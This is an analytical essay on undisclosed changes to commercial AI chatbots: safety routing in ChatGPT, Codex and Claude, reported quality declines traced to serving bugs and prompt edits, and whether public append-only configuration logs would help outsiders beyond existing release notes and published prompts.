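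OpenAI did not say when the test began, so outsiders cannot tell how much time passed between the first rerouted message and Turley's statement. If the test began after the 2 September announcement, the delay was at most 25 days.

Turley wrote that OpenAI routed each message separately, that switches were temporary, and that ChatGPT would say which model was active "when asked". A user therefore had to suspect a switch before she could learn of one. Even asking may have been unreliable. Lex, a pseudonymous author who examined 48 exchanges, found that questions about the model's own persona could trigger the safety model. If asking which model was active also triggered it, the user would have learned which model answered her question, but not which one wrote the earlier reply.

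Lex also found that the rule covered much more than acute distress. ChatGPT answered "Distil that last reply for me" with GPT-5, but sent "That's amazing, Nexus. Distil it now for me" to the safety model. (Nexus was the user's name for the chatbot.) This suggests that the friendly wording triggered the switch, though the classifier may also have considered the earlier conversation. All 48 exchanges come from tests with GPT-5 selected, so they show little about how often OpenAI rerouted messages meant for GPT-4o. The Decoder also reports what appeared to be another hidden model, gpt-5-a-t-mini, for requests that might be illegal.

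Whether OpenAI kept its May 2025 promise to communicate even subtle updates depends on what "GPT-4o" means. If the name refers to a set of weights, OpenAI had not updated them and had announced the routing weeks in advance. But to subscribers, GPT-4o is an option in a menu, and that option now sometimes produced answers from a different model. OpenAI's announcement had described a switch in a crisis. Turley mentioned "sensitive and emotional topics", a phrase that covers much ordinary conversation, only after users had discovered the switch.

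OpenAI soon changed again which model received sensitive messages. According to Digitpatrox's *OpenAI confirms GPT-5 is now better at handling mental and emotional distress*, the company updated GPT-5 Instant, a faster model, on 5 October and began sending those messages to it. OpenAI said Instant now handled them as well as GPT-5 Thinking.

### Rerouted programmers in 2026

OpenAI described its next safety routing in more detail. In February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model it considered capable enough at hacking to need extra safeguards. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* says that classifiers look for suspicious activity and send high-risk traffic to the less capable GPT-5.2. The page names both models, says the classifiers may flag legitimate work, and tells customers where to see which model answered.

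On 12 February, a subscriber using GPT-5.3-Codex noticed that the model had become much slower and felt different. He turned on detailed logging and found that gpt-5.2-2025-12-11 was answering instead, as he reported in *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026). OpenAI had added a rerouting notice to a test version of its command-line tool, but other versions did not have it yet.

At first, OpenAI applied many of these checks to whole accounts, so a flagged customer could get GPT-5.2 even for harmless requests. Customers could regain access by verifying their identity. The subscriber later wrote that the rerouting had returned even though he had verified his identity.

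Anthropic faced a similar dispute in June 2026 over its model Claude Fable 5. In the company's own apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered prompts that classifiers had flagged, for example for cybersecurity or biology. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the programming tool Claude Code recorded the switch only in a separate log event. Evaluators who wanted Fable 5's own score had to search the logs and remove the tasks that Opus 4.8 had answered.

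Anthropic also hid a safeguard against using Fable 5 to develop advanced AI models, disclosing it only in the model's system card, a long technical report. Accounts differ on whether the safeguard switched users to Opus 4.8 or made Fable 5's answers worse. Two days after the launch, Anthropic apologized and made the safeguard visible, telling Wired that it had "made the wrong tradeoff" (Tech Jacks Solutions, 2026).

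Anthropic now discloses more about model switches than ChatGPT did in September 2025. According to its newer help page, *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, users see a notice after a switch, and the reply is labeled with the name of the model that wrote it. Anthropic also names the models that receive flagged Fable requests, currently Opus 5 for biology and chemistry and Opus 4.8 for offensive hacking techniques. It warns that material the user did not type, such as a file or a search result, can trigger the switch.

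### What a log can record about a routing rule

For ChatGPT's safety routing, labelled entries might have looked like this (a reconstruction, with question marks where the public record gives no answer):

In September 2025, ChatGPT had a routing rule that applied to GPT-4o, GPT-5 and possibly other models. The rule could send traffic to gpt-5-chat-safety and possibly to other models. Its exact date, its version and the share of traffic it affected are unknown.

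5 October 2025      ChatGPT  routing rule, version ?
   may send to      GPT-5 Instant, others ?
   share of traffic ?
```

The first entry would have given the start date that OpenAI left out, and named the safety model before users found it in the technical data. A subscriber who noticed a sudden change of tone could have learned from the entry that a different model might have written the reply, but could not have used it to confirm that.

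She could not have worked out her own odds of being rerouted from the share of traffic either. If 5% of all messages are emotional and the rule reroutes 40% of those, the log would show a share of 2%. But somebody who uses ChatGPT only for spreadsheets would never get the safety model, while somebody who writes only about a bereavement would get it for 40% of replies.

A user would need a label on the reply to know which model answered a message. A public log could not provide this, because a list of rerouted messages, even without their text, would show when people had written something the classifier took for distress or crime. The label would name a snapshot, and the user could look up in the log when that snapshot entered service and which rule was in force.

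API customers can already get part of this. Anthropic promises in its documentation that the response after a fallback will include the name of the model that answered, and OpenAI promises the same for its request logs on its cyber safety page. But Abraham and Bucknall found that no provider discloses route assignment in its API responses. These statements are compatible if Abraham and Bucknall mean the whole route, including the rule that applied and the server that processed the request.

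### Reasons to keep the rule secret

Companies have a good reason not to publish their full safety-routing rules. An attacker who knew which phrases cause a switch to GPT-5.2 could reword a request until it reached GPT-5.3-Codex. Even a notice of the switch helps an attacker a little, because it shows whether each new wording worked. But the programmer in February discovered the switch without a notice, from the speed of the replies and a log file. A skilled attacker could do the same, so hiding the switch mainly keeps less technical users from noticing it.

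The case for secrecy is different when users are in distress rather than attacking the system. A notice that a safety model has taken over might make someone in a crisis feel watched or dismissed, and she might hide her feelings to get the old model back. This is a serious concern, although Turley did not give this reason in his statement. He described the system as a test, and BusinessGhana's *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system parental controls on ChatGPT* quotes his aim to "learn from real-world use before a wider rollout". A company that expects to revise a rule every few days may not want to explain each version.

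These reasons justify withholding the classifier and its threshold, but not the existence of the rule, its start date or the models it can choose, none of which would help an attacker much. OpenAI named GPT-5.2 as the destination for suspected hacking, where the risk from attackers is greatest, so it could have named gpt-5-chat-safety too. A company could log the rule as a digest, show the text to an auditor under a confidentiality agreement, and publish it once a new version had replaced it and the old one no longer helped anyone get around the new one.

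## Reported declines while the weights stayed the same

ChatGPT's safety routing sometimes gave users a different model without telling them. In other disputes, the company says the model hasn't changed, while users are sure it has become worse. Both can be right, because the same weights can give worse answers when the prompt, the sampling code or the servers change. In July 2023, OpenAI denied that GPT-4 had become worse. In December, it did not dispute new complaints but said it had not updated the model for nearly four weeks, a claim outsiders still can't check. Anthropic investigated two waves of complaints about Claude, in 2025 and 2026, and traced them to six causes, none in the weights.

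### What OpenAI denied in 2023

Peter Welinder, OpenAI's vice president for product, answered the complaints on Twitter on 13 July 2023, five days before Chen, Zaharia and Zou published their comparison of two GPT-4 snapshots. "No, we haven't made GPT-4 dumber," he wrote. "Quite the opposite: we make each new version smarter than the previous one" (quoted in The Decoder, 2023). He hypothesized that people who use the model more heavily notice problems they had missed before.

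Welinder denied that the model had declined, but his phrase "each new version" implies that it had changed. A week later, OpenAI conceded that although most of its measurements had improved, "there may be some tasks where the performance gets worse". The two statements are compatible, since a model can improve overall and get worse at one task. But a user whose task had suffered would have read Welinder as denying what OpenAI later admitted. According to *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, people who believed in the decline took OpenAI's denial as gaslighting. Willison (2023), in *Study claims ChatGPT is losing capability, but some experts aren’t convinced*, sided with the skeptics but thought that the lack of release notes might be the bigger story.

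By December, users were complaining that GPT-4 had become "lazy" and gave incomplete answers, especially when they asked for code. At 04:24 UTC on 8 December, OpenAI (2023) replied from ChatGPT's account on X: "we haven't updated the model since Nov 11th, and this certainly isn't intentional". OpenAI did not deny that the answers had become worse. It added that model behavior can be unpredictable and that it was looking into a fix.

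One user asked how a model could change its behavior if nobody had changed anything. In a follow-up post, quoted by Search Engine Roundtable (2023), OpenAI explained that it did not mean the model had "somehow changed itself since Nov 11th". It said that differences can be subtle and may affect only some prompts, so customers and employees take a long time to notice them. If so, the update of 11 November may have caused the laziness.

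The press read more into the post than it contained. Search Engine Roundtable concluded that OpenAI had made no changes at all since 11 November, and The Decoder's *OpenAI looks into complaints about "lazy" ChatGPT with GPT-4* took the post to be about GPT-4 Turbo, a newer version. OpenAI had written only "the model", and had not mentioned the system prompt, the tools or the routing. In February 2024 Altman announced that ChatGPT "should now be much less lazy", as reported by Nagpaul (2024), in *Sam Altman says ChatGPT ‘should now be much less lazy!’*

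### A run of identical digests

A configuration log could have supported the December denial. It might have looked like this, with an invented digest (a reconstruction, with question marks where the public record gives no answer):

```
              weights      system prompt   routing   serving code
11 November   a90e…51cc    ?               ?         ?
8 December    a90e…51cc    ?               ?         ?
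```

If OpenAI had signed the log's root once a day, it would have confirmed the same weights digest on each of the 27 days after the update. The matching digests would have been evidence against the popular suspicion that the company had swapped in quantized weights to save money, because a quantized file has a different digest. They would not have ruled out quantization entirely, since serving code can also reduce the precision of the weights while loading an unchanged file.

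An unchanged first column would have supported only the sentence OpenAI wrote. The broader claim that nothing in ChatGPT had changed would have required all four columns to stay the same. Even then, the answers could have become worse. Someone replying to OpenAI's post wondered whether a model that is told the date might imitate people who do less work in winter. A log could not have ruled out this guess, because the digest of the prompt template would have left out the date.

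A run of identical digests also doesn't show what effect the change just before it had. If the 11 November update had made GPT-4 lazier at a few kinds of task, and people had needed four weeks to agree on this, the log would have looked the same as it does above.

### Three faults in serving Claude

In early August 2025, some users began to report worse answers from Claude. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (17 September 2025) attributes the decline to three bugs in the systems that run the model. Anthropic runs Claude on chips from Amazon, Nvidia and Google, and sells it through its own API, Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI. A bug can therefore affect one model on one kind of chip without changing other users' answers. The company wrote that it never reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load.

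| Fault | Began | Fix or rollback | Requests affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August | from 4 September | Sonnet 4: 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| Corrupted output | 25 August | 2 September | no share published |
| Error in choosing the next token | 25 or 26 August | 4 September (Haiku 3.5), 12 September (Opus 3) | no share published |

Anthropic does not give the day it understood each fault, so the dates of the fixes are the best guide. The first fault was fixed after 30 days and the second after 8. The third lasted 9 or 10 days on Haiku 3.5 and 8 days longer on Opus 3.

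The first fault was in the routing. Anthropic was preparing a version of Claude Sonnet 4 that could process a million tokens at once, and had configured separate servers for it. From 5 August, some short requests went to those servers and got worse answers, though Anthropic doesn't explain why. On 29 August a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, sent many more short requests there, and the worst hour was on 31 August.

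About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Even a fault in 0.8% of requests can affect that many people. If each request had been misrouted independently at that rate, a user would have had a 30% chance of at least one misrouted request after 44 requests (1 − 0.992⁴⁴ ≈ 0.30). But the routing was "sticky", meaning that after one request went to a wrong server, the following ones usually did too. Some users could therefore get many bad answers while others using the same model noticed nothing.

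The second fault came from a wrong setting on the servers that use Google's TPU chips. A speed optimization occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that rarely fit the context. Some answers to English questions contained Thai or Chinese characters, and some code contained obvious syntax errors. The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

The third fault involved how Anthropic's software chooses each token. After the model calculates a probability for every candidate token, the software keeps the most likely ones, until their combined probability reaches a threshold such as 0.999, and picks one of those at random. To find them quickly across many chips, it used a shortcut called approximate top-k, which may make mistakes about the least likely tokens, but those hardly matter.

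In December 2024, engineers noticed that the TPU software sometimes dropped the most likely token when the temperature was zero. The model calculated probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip, converted some steps to 32 bits. The 16-bit format stores 0.4005 and 0.4010 as the same number, while the 32-bit format stores them as different numbers. Two steps could therefore rank different tokens first, and the most likely token could be lost. The engineers added a workaround, then replaced it with a proper fix in late August 2025. Removing the workaround exposed a different bug that it had been hiding, in which approximate top-k returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations.

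Suppose a model has to continue "2 + 2 =" and gives "4" a probability of 96%, "four" 3% and "5" 1%. If the software drops "4", the other two share the whole probability, and "5" comes up 25% of the time. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, because the bug depended on which operations ran before and after it and on whether the engineers had debugging tools on. Anthropic could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 but rolled back the change there too. Anthropic then replaced the shortcut with an exact calculation.

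### Why a spike in complaints was not enough

Anthropic knew when it had made each of these changes, but it did not immediately connect the jump in complaints on 29 August with that day's load-balancing change, because the change looked routine. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to users' conversations. Its evaluations missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

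Dilution is another likely reason. Suppose a model normally fails 10% of test questions and a wrong server raises that to 50%. If 0.8% of requests go to a wrong server, the overall failure rate rises from 10% to 10.32%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, a tester would need about 140,000 questions for each version. If 16% of requests went to a wrong server, the overall failure rate would be 16.4%, and the tester would need fewer than 500 questions for each version.

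Users learned about the faults in stages. Willison, in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, quotes a notice saying that Opus 4.1 had been worse for 56.5 hours, from 17:30 UTC on 25 August to 02:00 UTC on 28 August, because of a "rollout of our inference stack" that Anthropic had since rolled back. He found this notable because complaints about declining quality often turn out to be unfounded. The status page *Model output quality* (Anthropic, 2025) described the routing fault on 9 September, 35 days after it began, without identifying it as a routing fault. It reported that a fix "has been rolled out". According to the postmortem, Anthropic did not complete the rollout on its own platform until 16 September, so some users may have had the fault for another week after the company declared it resolved.

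A log that covered serving software might have contained these lines (a reconstruction, with question marks where the public record gives no answer):

```
5 August       routing            Sonnet 4          ?
25 August      server settings    TPU servers       new digest
25 or 26 Aug   sampling code      TPU servers       new digest
28 August      server settings    Opus 4.1          old digest
29 August      load balancing     ?                 new digest
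2 September    server settings    Sonnet 4          old digest
4 September    routing            share rising      new digest
4 September    sampling code      Haiku 3.5         old digest
12 September   sampling code      Opus 3            old digest
```

The first line is the most doubtful. Anthropic does not say what triggered the misrouting, and engineers writing an entry would have described the rule they intended, which sent long requests to the new servers. To show that short requests were going there too, the log would have needed the measured share of traffic reaching each group of servers. The jump after 29 August would have stood out in that figure.

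The log entries for the corrupted output would have been more useful. The dates suggest that the notice quoted by Willison concerns this fault. If it does, Anthropic restored the old settings for Opus 4.1 on 28 August but left Sonnet 4 on the new ones for five more days. A Sonnet 4 user who found Thai characters in her answers could have seen from the log that Opus 4.1 had just returned to an old digest and Sonnet 4 had not.

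For the third fault, a log would have given the right date but pointed to the sampling code, although the bug was in the compiler. The compiler's digest may not have changed in August, since the bug was already there. Readers could have used the log to decide what to roll back, but not to find what needed repair. The postmortem gives both 25 and 26 August for this deployment, and a timestamp would have shown which was right.

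None of these entries would have shown that the faults were accidents. The blog post *Anthropic finally admits the Claude quality degradation, weeks too late* (2025) cited the tighter usage limits Anthropic introduced on 28 August as grounds for suspecting that the company had made Claude worse to cope with demand. The author demanded change logs, routing percentages and exact rollout times as proof otherwise. A public entry for a load-balancing change the next day, 29 August, would probably have strengthened his suspicion.

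### Claude Code in the spring of 2026

Complaints returned in March 2026, this time about Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the problems to three changes to Claude Code and related products, and says that the API and the software that runs the models were unaffected. Anyone who retested Claude Opus 4.6 through the API would therefore have found nothing wrong.

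| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March | 7 April | 34 |
| Older reasoning deleted on every turn | 26 March | 10 April | 15 |
| Limits on the length of answers in the system prompt | 16 April | 20 April | 4 |

The effort setting determines how long the model thinks before it answers. At the high setting, Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. Anthropic found in tests that medium effort slightly lowered intelligence but made waits much shorter, so it made medium the default. It later called this the wrong tradeoff. Anthropic announced the change in the release notes for version 2.1.68 and explained it in a message inside the program. After complaints, it made the setting more visible, but most users stayed on medium. Some were presumably content with it. Others may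 have felt that Claude had become less intelligent without thinking of the setting. If a message on their own screen did not help them, an entry in a public log probably would not have helped either.

The second change contained a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that Claude can see why it made its edits. Anthropic wanted to delete old reasoning once, when a user came back after more than an hour, to make the return faster and cheaper. Instead, the program deleted all but the latest block of reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session. Claude kept working with less and less of its earlier reasoning available, and became forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic believes the same bug made people use up their usage limits faster.

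The code had passed human and automated reviews and several kinds of tests. Two unrelated experiments made the bug hard for Anthropic to reproduce internally, and the company took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

The third change was a line in the system prompt instructing the model to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and final answers to 100 words or fewer, unless the task needed more detail. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. In response to the complaints, Anthropic removed lines one at a time and ran a wider set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and the new Opus 4.7.

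That line arrived on the same day as Opus 4.7, which became the default for some subscribers, according to Anthropic (2026). People whose programs got worse that week could reasonably have blamed the new weights. Separate log entries for the model and the prompt would have shown them another possible cause, and the full text of the prompt would have let them test the old model with and without the new line.

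Anthropic's *Changelog* for Claude Code lists the return to high effort for certain groups of customers as the second of 25 items in the 7 April release. It has no entry for the deletion of old reasoning, its repair or the prompt line. A user who searched it for an explanation of Claude's forgetfulness could easily have found the wrong one. The 10 April release contained the unlisted repair, but its notes list a fix for a different problem, in which resumed sessions lost their context.

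### Searching hundreds of harmless entries

Claude Code had 13 listed releases between 26 March and 10 April, with hundreds of items among them, and that was only the program on the user's computer. A log for a whole service would be longer. Suppose the company behind Larch, the invented chatbot, logs 20 changes a day, including its serving software. A fault enters on the first day, and the complaints become too frequent to ignore 24 days later, the interval between 5 and 29 August. An investigator who needs half an hour per entry would face this:

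| What the investigator knows | Entries to search | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Answers became worse at some point in the 24 days | 480 | 240 |
| The fault affects one model, which a quarter of the entries concern | 120 | 60 |
| It also affects only one kind of chip, a third of those | 40 | 20 |
| Complaints jumped on a single day, with model and chip unknown | 20 | 10 |

The second and third rows require labelled entries, since a digest alone does not identify the model or the chip. The last row requires only timestamps and leaves the fewest entries to check, but this search can miss the original fault. A search of the entries for 29 August 2025 might have found the load-balancing change. Reversing that change would have reduced the damage but left the original routing fault, which was 24 days older.

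The company can search faster by running the configuration from the middle of the period, checking for the fault, and repeating the process on the half that must contain the cause. Nine such tests are enough for 480 entries, since 2⁹ is 512. Outsiders cannot do this because they have no access to the old configurations. Each test works only if it can detect the fault, which at a share of 0.8% could take the 140,000 questions calculated above. Three overlapping faults make the search harder, because removing one may leave the answers looking just as bad.

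OpenAI carried out such a search in October 2025, after complaints about its programming tool Codex. Tibo (2025), in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, describes how engineers spent a week proposing explanations and testing them one by one. The team removed more than 60 feature flags, which are switches for turning parts of the software on and off, and reviewed more than 100 code changes to one API and its libraries. It found no single large cause. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, and a bug that made the model switch languages mid-sentence had affected less than 0.25% of sessions.

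Two of the team's findings show that a log can draw attention to a harmless change or fail to show a real decline. The API had begun to add two extra line breaks around the description of the model's tools. This would have changed a digest of the assembled input, and the timing might have looked suspicious, but the team concluded that the line breaks made no difference. More and more sessions had also become so long that Codex had to summarize the conversation and start again from the summary, which made its answers worse. That trend came at least partly from how people used the program, so a log of identical digests would have been accurate without showing that users' results were getting worse.

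### How much time an entry could save

In each case, a log entry could have saved at most the time between the change and its reversal. For the effort setting, it would have saved almost nothing, because Anthropic had already announced the change. For the length limits, it could have saved up to four days. For the load-balancing change, it could have saved up to six days, from 29 August until the first routing fix, but only if somebody had picked out one ordinary entry among that day's changes.

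A log would probably have helped most with the deletion of old reasoning. An entry for 26 March would have described what Anthropic meant to do, perhaps as "clear older reasoning when a session resumes after an hour". The entry would have been wrong about how often the deletion happened, but it would have matched the symptom. A programmer who noticed Claude forgetting things after a break could have spent an afternoon comparing a fresh session with one left idle for an hour, then sent Anthropic the result. Anthropic says that users who reported specific, reproducible examples made it possible to find these faults.

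By contrast, a log entry would have explained little about the August 2025 change to the sampling code. It would have correctly described the change as a bug fix. Outsiders could not have known that the old workaround had been suppressing another bug, and the engineers who removed it did not know either. At best, the engineers could have used the entry to decide which change to undo first.

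## What change notices and published prompts already provide

Most of what outsiders know about these episodes comes from ordinary documents. OpenAI explained the GPT-4o update in a blog post, xAI explained Grok's July posts in a thread on X, and Anthropic published a postmortem of Claude's faults. All three did so without a configuration log. If companies describe their changes in release notes, publish their prompts and explain their mistakes, a log might add too little to justify the effort of keeping it. The case for a log therefore depends on how good the existing disclosure is.

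### Twenty-nine questions for nine companies

The most systematic measurement is the Silent Updates Scorecard, from the Abraham and Bucknall paper that supplied the definition of a silent change. It covers nine companies that sell access to their own models (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21) and seven hosts, such as Amazon's Bedrock and Together AI, that serve models from several companies.

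The scorecard has 29 questions about each of the nine companies, on topics such as version names, changelogs, the retirement of old models and safety tests. Most answers earn 0 or 1 point, but some numerical answers, such as how many days of notice a company gives before retiring a model, can earn up to 3. The maximum total is 37.

One person did the scoring and recorded more than 270 pieces of evidence, each with its source, access date and exact wording. When a company's current documentation was incomplete or had changed, the rater consulted archived copies from one, three, six and twelve months earlier. A co-author checked whether the evidence supported each score but did not score the companies separately, so it is unclear how closely a second rater would have agreed.

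The average was 16.4 points, or 44.4% of the maximum. OpenAI had the most points (23) and Meta the fewest (8). These results bear most directly on silent changes:

| What outsiders can find | Companies |
|---|---|
| Versioned or dated model names in the API | 9 of 9 |
| A public changelog or release notes | 8 of 9 |
| Safety-relevant changes marked in those notes | 2 of 9 |
| A changelog that software can read | 2 of 9 |
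| Chatbot updates in the developers' changelog | 1 of 7 |
| The dated snapshot behind the chatbot | 0 of 7 |
| The exact snapshot used in a published safety evaluation | 1 of 9 |
| A way to tie an API response to a published evaluation | 0 of 9 |

To pass the test in the last row, an outsider would have to match an API response to the published evaluation of the model that wrote it. Anthropic came closest, stating in its report on Claude Opus 4.7 that it ran its evaluations on the final released snapshot. But some results for dangerous capabilities are the highest from several internal versions, including versions without safeguards, so not all of the published results describe the model that customers use.

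The totals are a poor measure of how well a company informs its chatbot's users. Only two of the 37 points concern the chatbot, so a company could score 35 while telling those users nothing. None of the 29 questions covers publishing system prompts, and Anthropic and xAI received no credit for publishing theirs. A low score reflects only what outsiders could find, so it is not evidence of misconduct.

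A model developer's notice may not apply to people who use the model through another company's service. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, but Amazon's Bedrock listed the model until 10 September. A Bedrock customer would need to check Amazon's notices as well as Anthropic's.

### OpenAI's notes on its models

The best entries in OpenAI's Model Release Notes come close to labelled log entries. In March 2026, when OpenAI retired the GPT-5.1 models from ChatGPT, it listed the newer models that would continue existing conversations. A week later it announced that GPT-5.4 mini would answer paying users who had reached their limit for GPT-5.4 Thinking. GPT-5.4 mini does not appear in the menu, so the note could have explained a sudden drop in quality late in a long session.

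But the notes never give the dated snapshot behind a ChatGPT model, and the entry for GPT-5's launch has no date at all. They record GPT-5.1's retirement but not its launch, and they first mention GPT-5.2 Instant in an announcement that OpenAI had edited the model's prompt. A reader would have to search the company's other product news pages to reconstruct what ChatGPT was serving in a given week. The entry for an update to GPT-4o mini on 5 November 2024 lists the subscription plans that received it but not what changed.

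In its May 2025 account of the sycophancy problem, OpenAI promised to explain known limitations whenever it announced an incremental update. It did so for a voice update that June, warning of unintended sounds resembling advertisements. The six entries about its Instant models between October 2025 and May 2026 describe improvements and mention only one drawback, the loss of a writing tool called canvas. These entries are probably incomplete, because any update can make some answers worse, as OpenAI acknowledged in 2023.

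Even a dated entry can leave the timing uncertain. OpenAI's notes give 3 October 2025 as the day it began to release the GPT-5 Instant update for conversations with people in distress, whereas the Digitpatrox report gives 5 October. The rollout was gradual, which may explain the difference. A log that recorded the share of traffic receiving the update would have shown the rollout's progress each day.

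### One version of Claude's prompt

Anthropic began publishing the system prompts of its chat apps in August 2024. The first ones were dated 12 July 2024, and the company promised to add later changes, according to Willison (2024). Its pages now have several dated entries for some models, so readers can compare successive versions. OpenAI publishes far less about ChatGPT's prompts.

The collection is incomplete. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company publishes a single version of the core prompt for current models, which applies only to some of the chats that don't search the web. It does not publish the versions for its other chats, including every chat that searches the web. Updates to the published prompt also do not apply to the API. An apparently older copy of the page lacks the sentence about unpublished versions, so its readers could easily have assumed that Anthropic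 was showing them the prompt for every chat.

In February 2025, the part of xAI's Grok prompt about search results contained an instruction to ignore sources critical of Musk and Trump. If somebody added a similar line to the prompt that Claude uses for web search, the published version could stay the same. The page of published prompts also does not mention Claude Code, whose prompt gained the harmful limits on answer length in April 2026.

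Anthropic could close part of this gap without publishing more text. If it logged a digest for every version and kept publishing the text of one, readers would know how many versions existed and when each changed. A user who noticed odd answers only in chats with web search could then check whether the web search version had changed the same day.

### Existing logs of serving software

A few companies already keep public logs of the software on their AI servers, mainly to protect privacy. The best known is Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests too complex for the user's own device. When Apple introduced the service in 2024, it promised to publish every production version of the software and list it in an "append-only and cryptographically tamper-proof transparency log" (Willison, 2024). The user's device sends data only to servers that can prove they are running listed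 software.

Chatbot apps generally don't check that a server is running publicly listed code before sending it messages. If X had refused to pass posts to any Grok server running unlisted code, xAI's update of 7 July 2025 would either have left a public entry or stopped the bot from replying. Researchers could then have looked for the old instructions in the published software, although they would not have found them if xAI kept them in a separate settings file.

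Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* also requires that the system give Apple's own staff no way around its privacy protections, even when they are repairing a serious outage, and no way to gain wider access by loading extra software onto a running server. A similar rule at xAI might have stopped the unauthorized prompt edit of May 2025, but only if the system treated prompts as strictly as programs.

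In June 2026 Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centers, where it runs on Nvidia chips (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla 2026). In *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple describes an append-only ledger of all the Google hardware in the system and promises to publish all the binaries (compiled programs) that the servers run. Some protections were unfinished, and Apple planned to phase them in during a summer preview.

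Apple does not say there whether it will also log weights and prompts. A passage from its original announcement, reproduced on the German site ComputerBase, lists the operating system, applications and "all relevant executables". Weights are data that a program loads, so a new model might not produce a log entry. Someone who found Apple's assistant more flattering than it was a week earlier could check whether the server software had changed, but might not learn whether the model had.

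Google has a comparable service, Private AI Compute, and provisions its model servers only after they pass a cryptographic check. NCC Group's *Google Private AI Compute Review* describes an outside review in which ten consultants spent 100 person-days, partly on the cryptography of the service's log. Tinfoil, a small provider, records digests of its serving code in Sigstore, a public software log that other organizations also use. This makes it harder for Tinfoil to show different histories to different customers, because it would need the log operator's cooperation.

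These services weaken the objection that nobody could log the software behind a large AI product. But their designers wanted to prove that the servers do not leak users' data, so a server can pass every check even if its model praises bad business plans.

### What append-only adds to a changelog

An ordinary changelog is a web page that its owner can rewrite at any time. With an append-only log and saved roots, people can detect rewrites, false dates and conflicting versions of the record.

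OpenAI has made small edits to old entries in its notes without marking the changes. In a copy whose newest entry is from 28 May 2026, OpenAI wrote in the entry about GPT-5-Codex-Mini that its programming tools will "offer you to switch" to the smaller model. A later copy has "the option to switch" instead, and a stray comma is gone from the June 2025 entry about o4-mini. Neither edit matters, but a reader who saw only the later copy could not tell whether OpenAI had corrected the grammar or removed an embarrassing admission.

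The date on an entry is not secure either. When OpenAI announced an update to GPT-4o in March 2025, Willison complained that the release notes were "limited to a single tweet". OpenAI's page now has a long entry for that update, dated 27 March. Either he missed it, or OpenAI added it after his complaint, perhaps only a few hours later. If a log's operator had signed a root that day, the root would show whether the entry was already there.

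A website can also send different text to different visitors, for instance based on their country or account. Two readers would have to compare the whole page to notice. With a log, they would only need to compare one short signed root, though most readers would not bother.

Web archives offer some of this protection. If an archive saved a page on Monday and the company rewrote it on Tuesday, the old text survives. But if the archive didn't save the page again until Friday, it has no record of an entry that appeared on Tuesday and disappeared on Thursday. With the scorecard's four archived copies, a change made eight months before the scoring date would appear only as a difference between the copies from twelve and six months before that date.

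A company could make its existing notes tamper-evident with very little effort. Every night, a program could compute the digest of the page and submit it to a log that somebody else runs. The company could still correct the page's grammar, and anyone with an old copy could prove that the company had published it. The company would not need to log its weights or prompts.

There is no sign that anyone dishonestly backdated or deleted a change notice in the episodes covered here. Usually, the problem was that no notice existed. OpenAI's notes have no entry for the prompt edit of 27 April 2025, and an append-only version of the page would have had the same gap. In these cases, software that wrote an entry for every change would have helped more than protection against tampering.

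### The case for relying on notices

Opponents of a log can point out that users found the most serious faults quickly and that the companies soon admitted them. The press reported Altman's admission about GPT-4o two days after the rollout began. xAI confirmed the February edit to Grok on the day users exposed it, and the May edit within two days. Someone would have had to notice a log entry within those few hours or days for it to make a difference.

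The companies' explanations also contained information that a log would have left out. OpenAI described a reward signal based on thumbs-up ratings. Anthropic traced a fault to a mismatch between two number formats and a bug that an old workaround had hidden. A digest of the new weights or sampling code would not have revealed these details. For preventing another sycophantic model, a frank report from the developer is more useful than a log.

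Notices are also easier to provide than a log. Suppose the law required a company to announce each change to a chatbot on the day it took effect, with a version name, and to publish a report within a week of discovering a serious fault. The company would need a few careful writers, but no cryptography and no server check that could block an urgent repair while the log was unavailable. Readers would get a paragraph about the change that mattered instead of having to search for it among hundreds of harmless log entries.

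For the GPT-4o update, a change notice would have been mostly sufficient. A notice on 24 April with a version name and a plain description of the new training would have been more useful to most people than a digest. The case for relying on notices is weaker for changes that cause no public outcry.

### Changes that nobody complained about

The argument that users notice faults within days relies on a biased sample, because an episode usually becomes public only after somebody has noticed it. Suppose the company behind Larch, the invented chatbot, makes 50 harmful changes in a year, and users discover five of them within a week but never discover the other 45. Anyone who studied Larch's documented faults would see five quick discoveries and might conclude that users are good at detecting harmful changes, even though users missed 90% of them.

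Some changes are clearly not announced promptly, though nobody knows what proportion. OpenAI took 25 days to disclose that it had accidentally reduced GPT-5.2's Extended thinking time. The 37 suspected changes that Chauvin and colleagues detected in 2025 remain unexplained. Many may have been harmless, but without records outsiders cannot easily tell which.

A company also cannot announce a change it does not know it has made, even if it has sincerely promised to announce every change. The return of Grok's old instructions in July 2025 was such a change.

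Reports written afterward can leave basic facts unsettled. OpenAI's two statements leave it unclear whether ChatGPT's prompt changed together with GPT-4o's weights, and Anthropic's postmortem gives two dates for the same deployment. A log could have settled these narrow questions even if it added nothing to the larger explanation.

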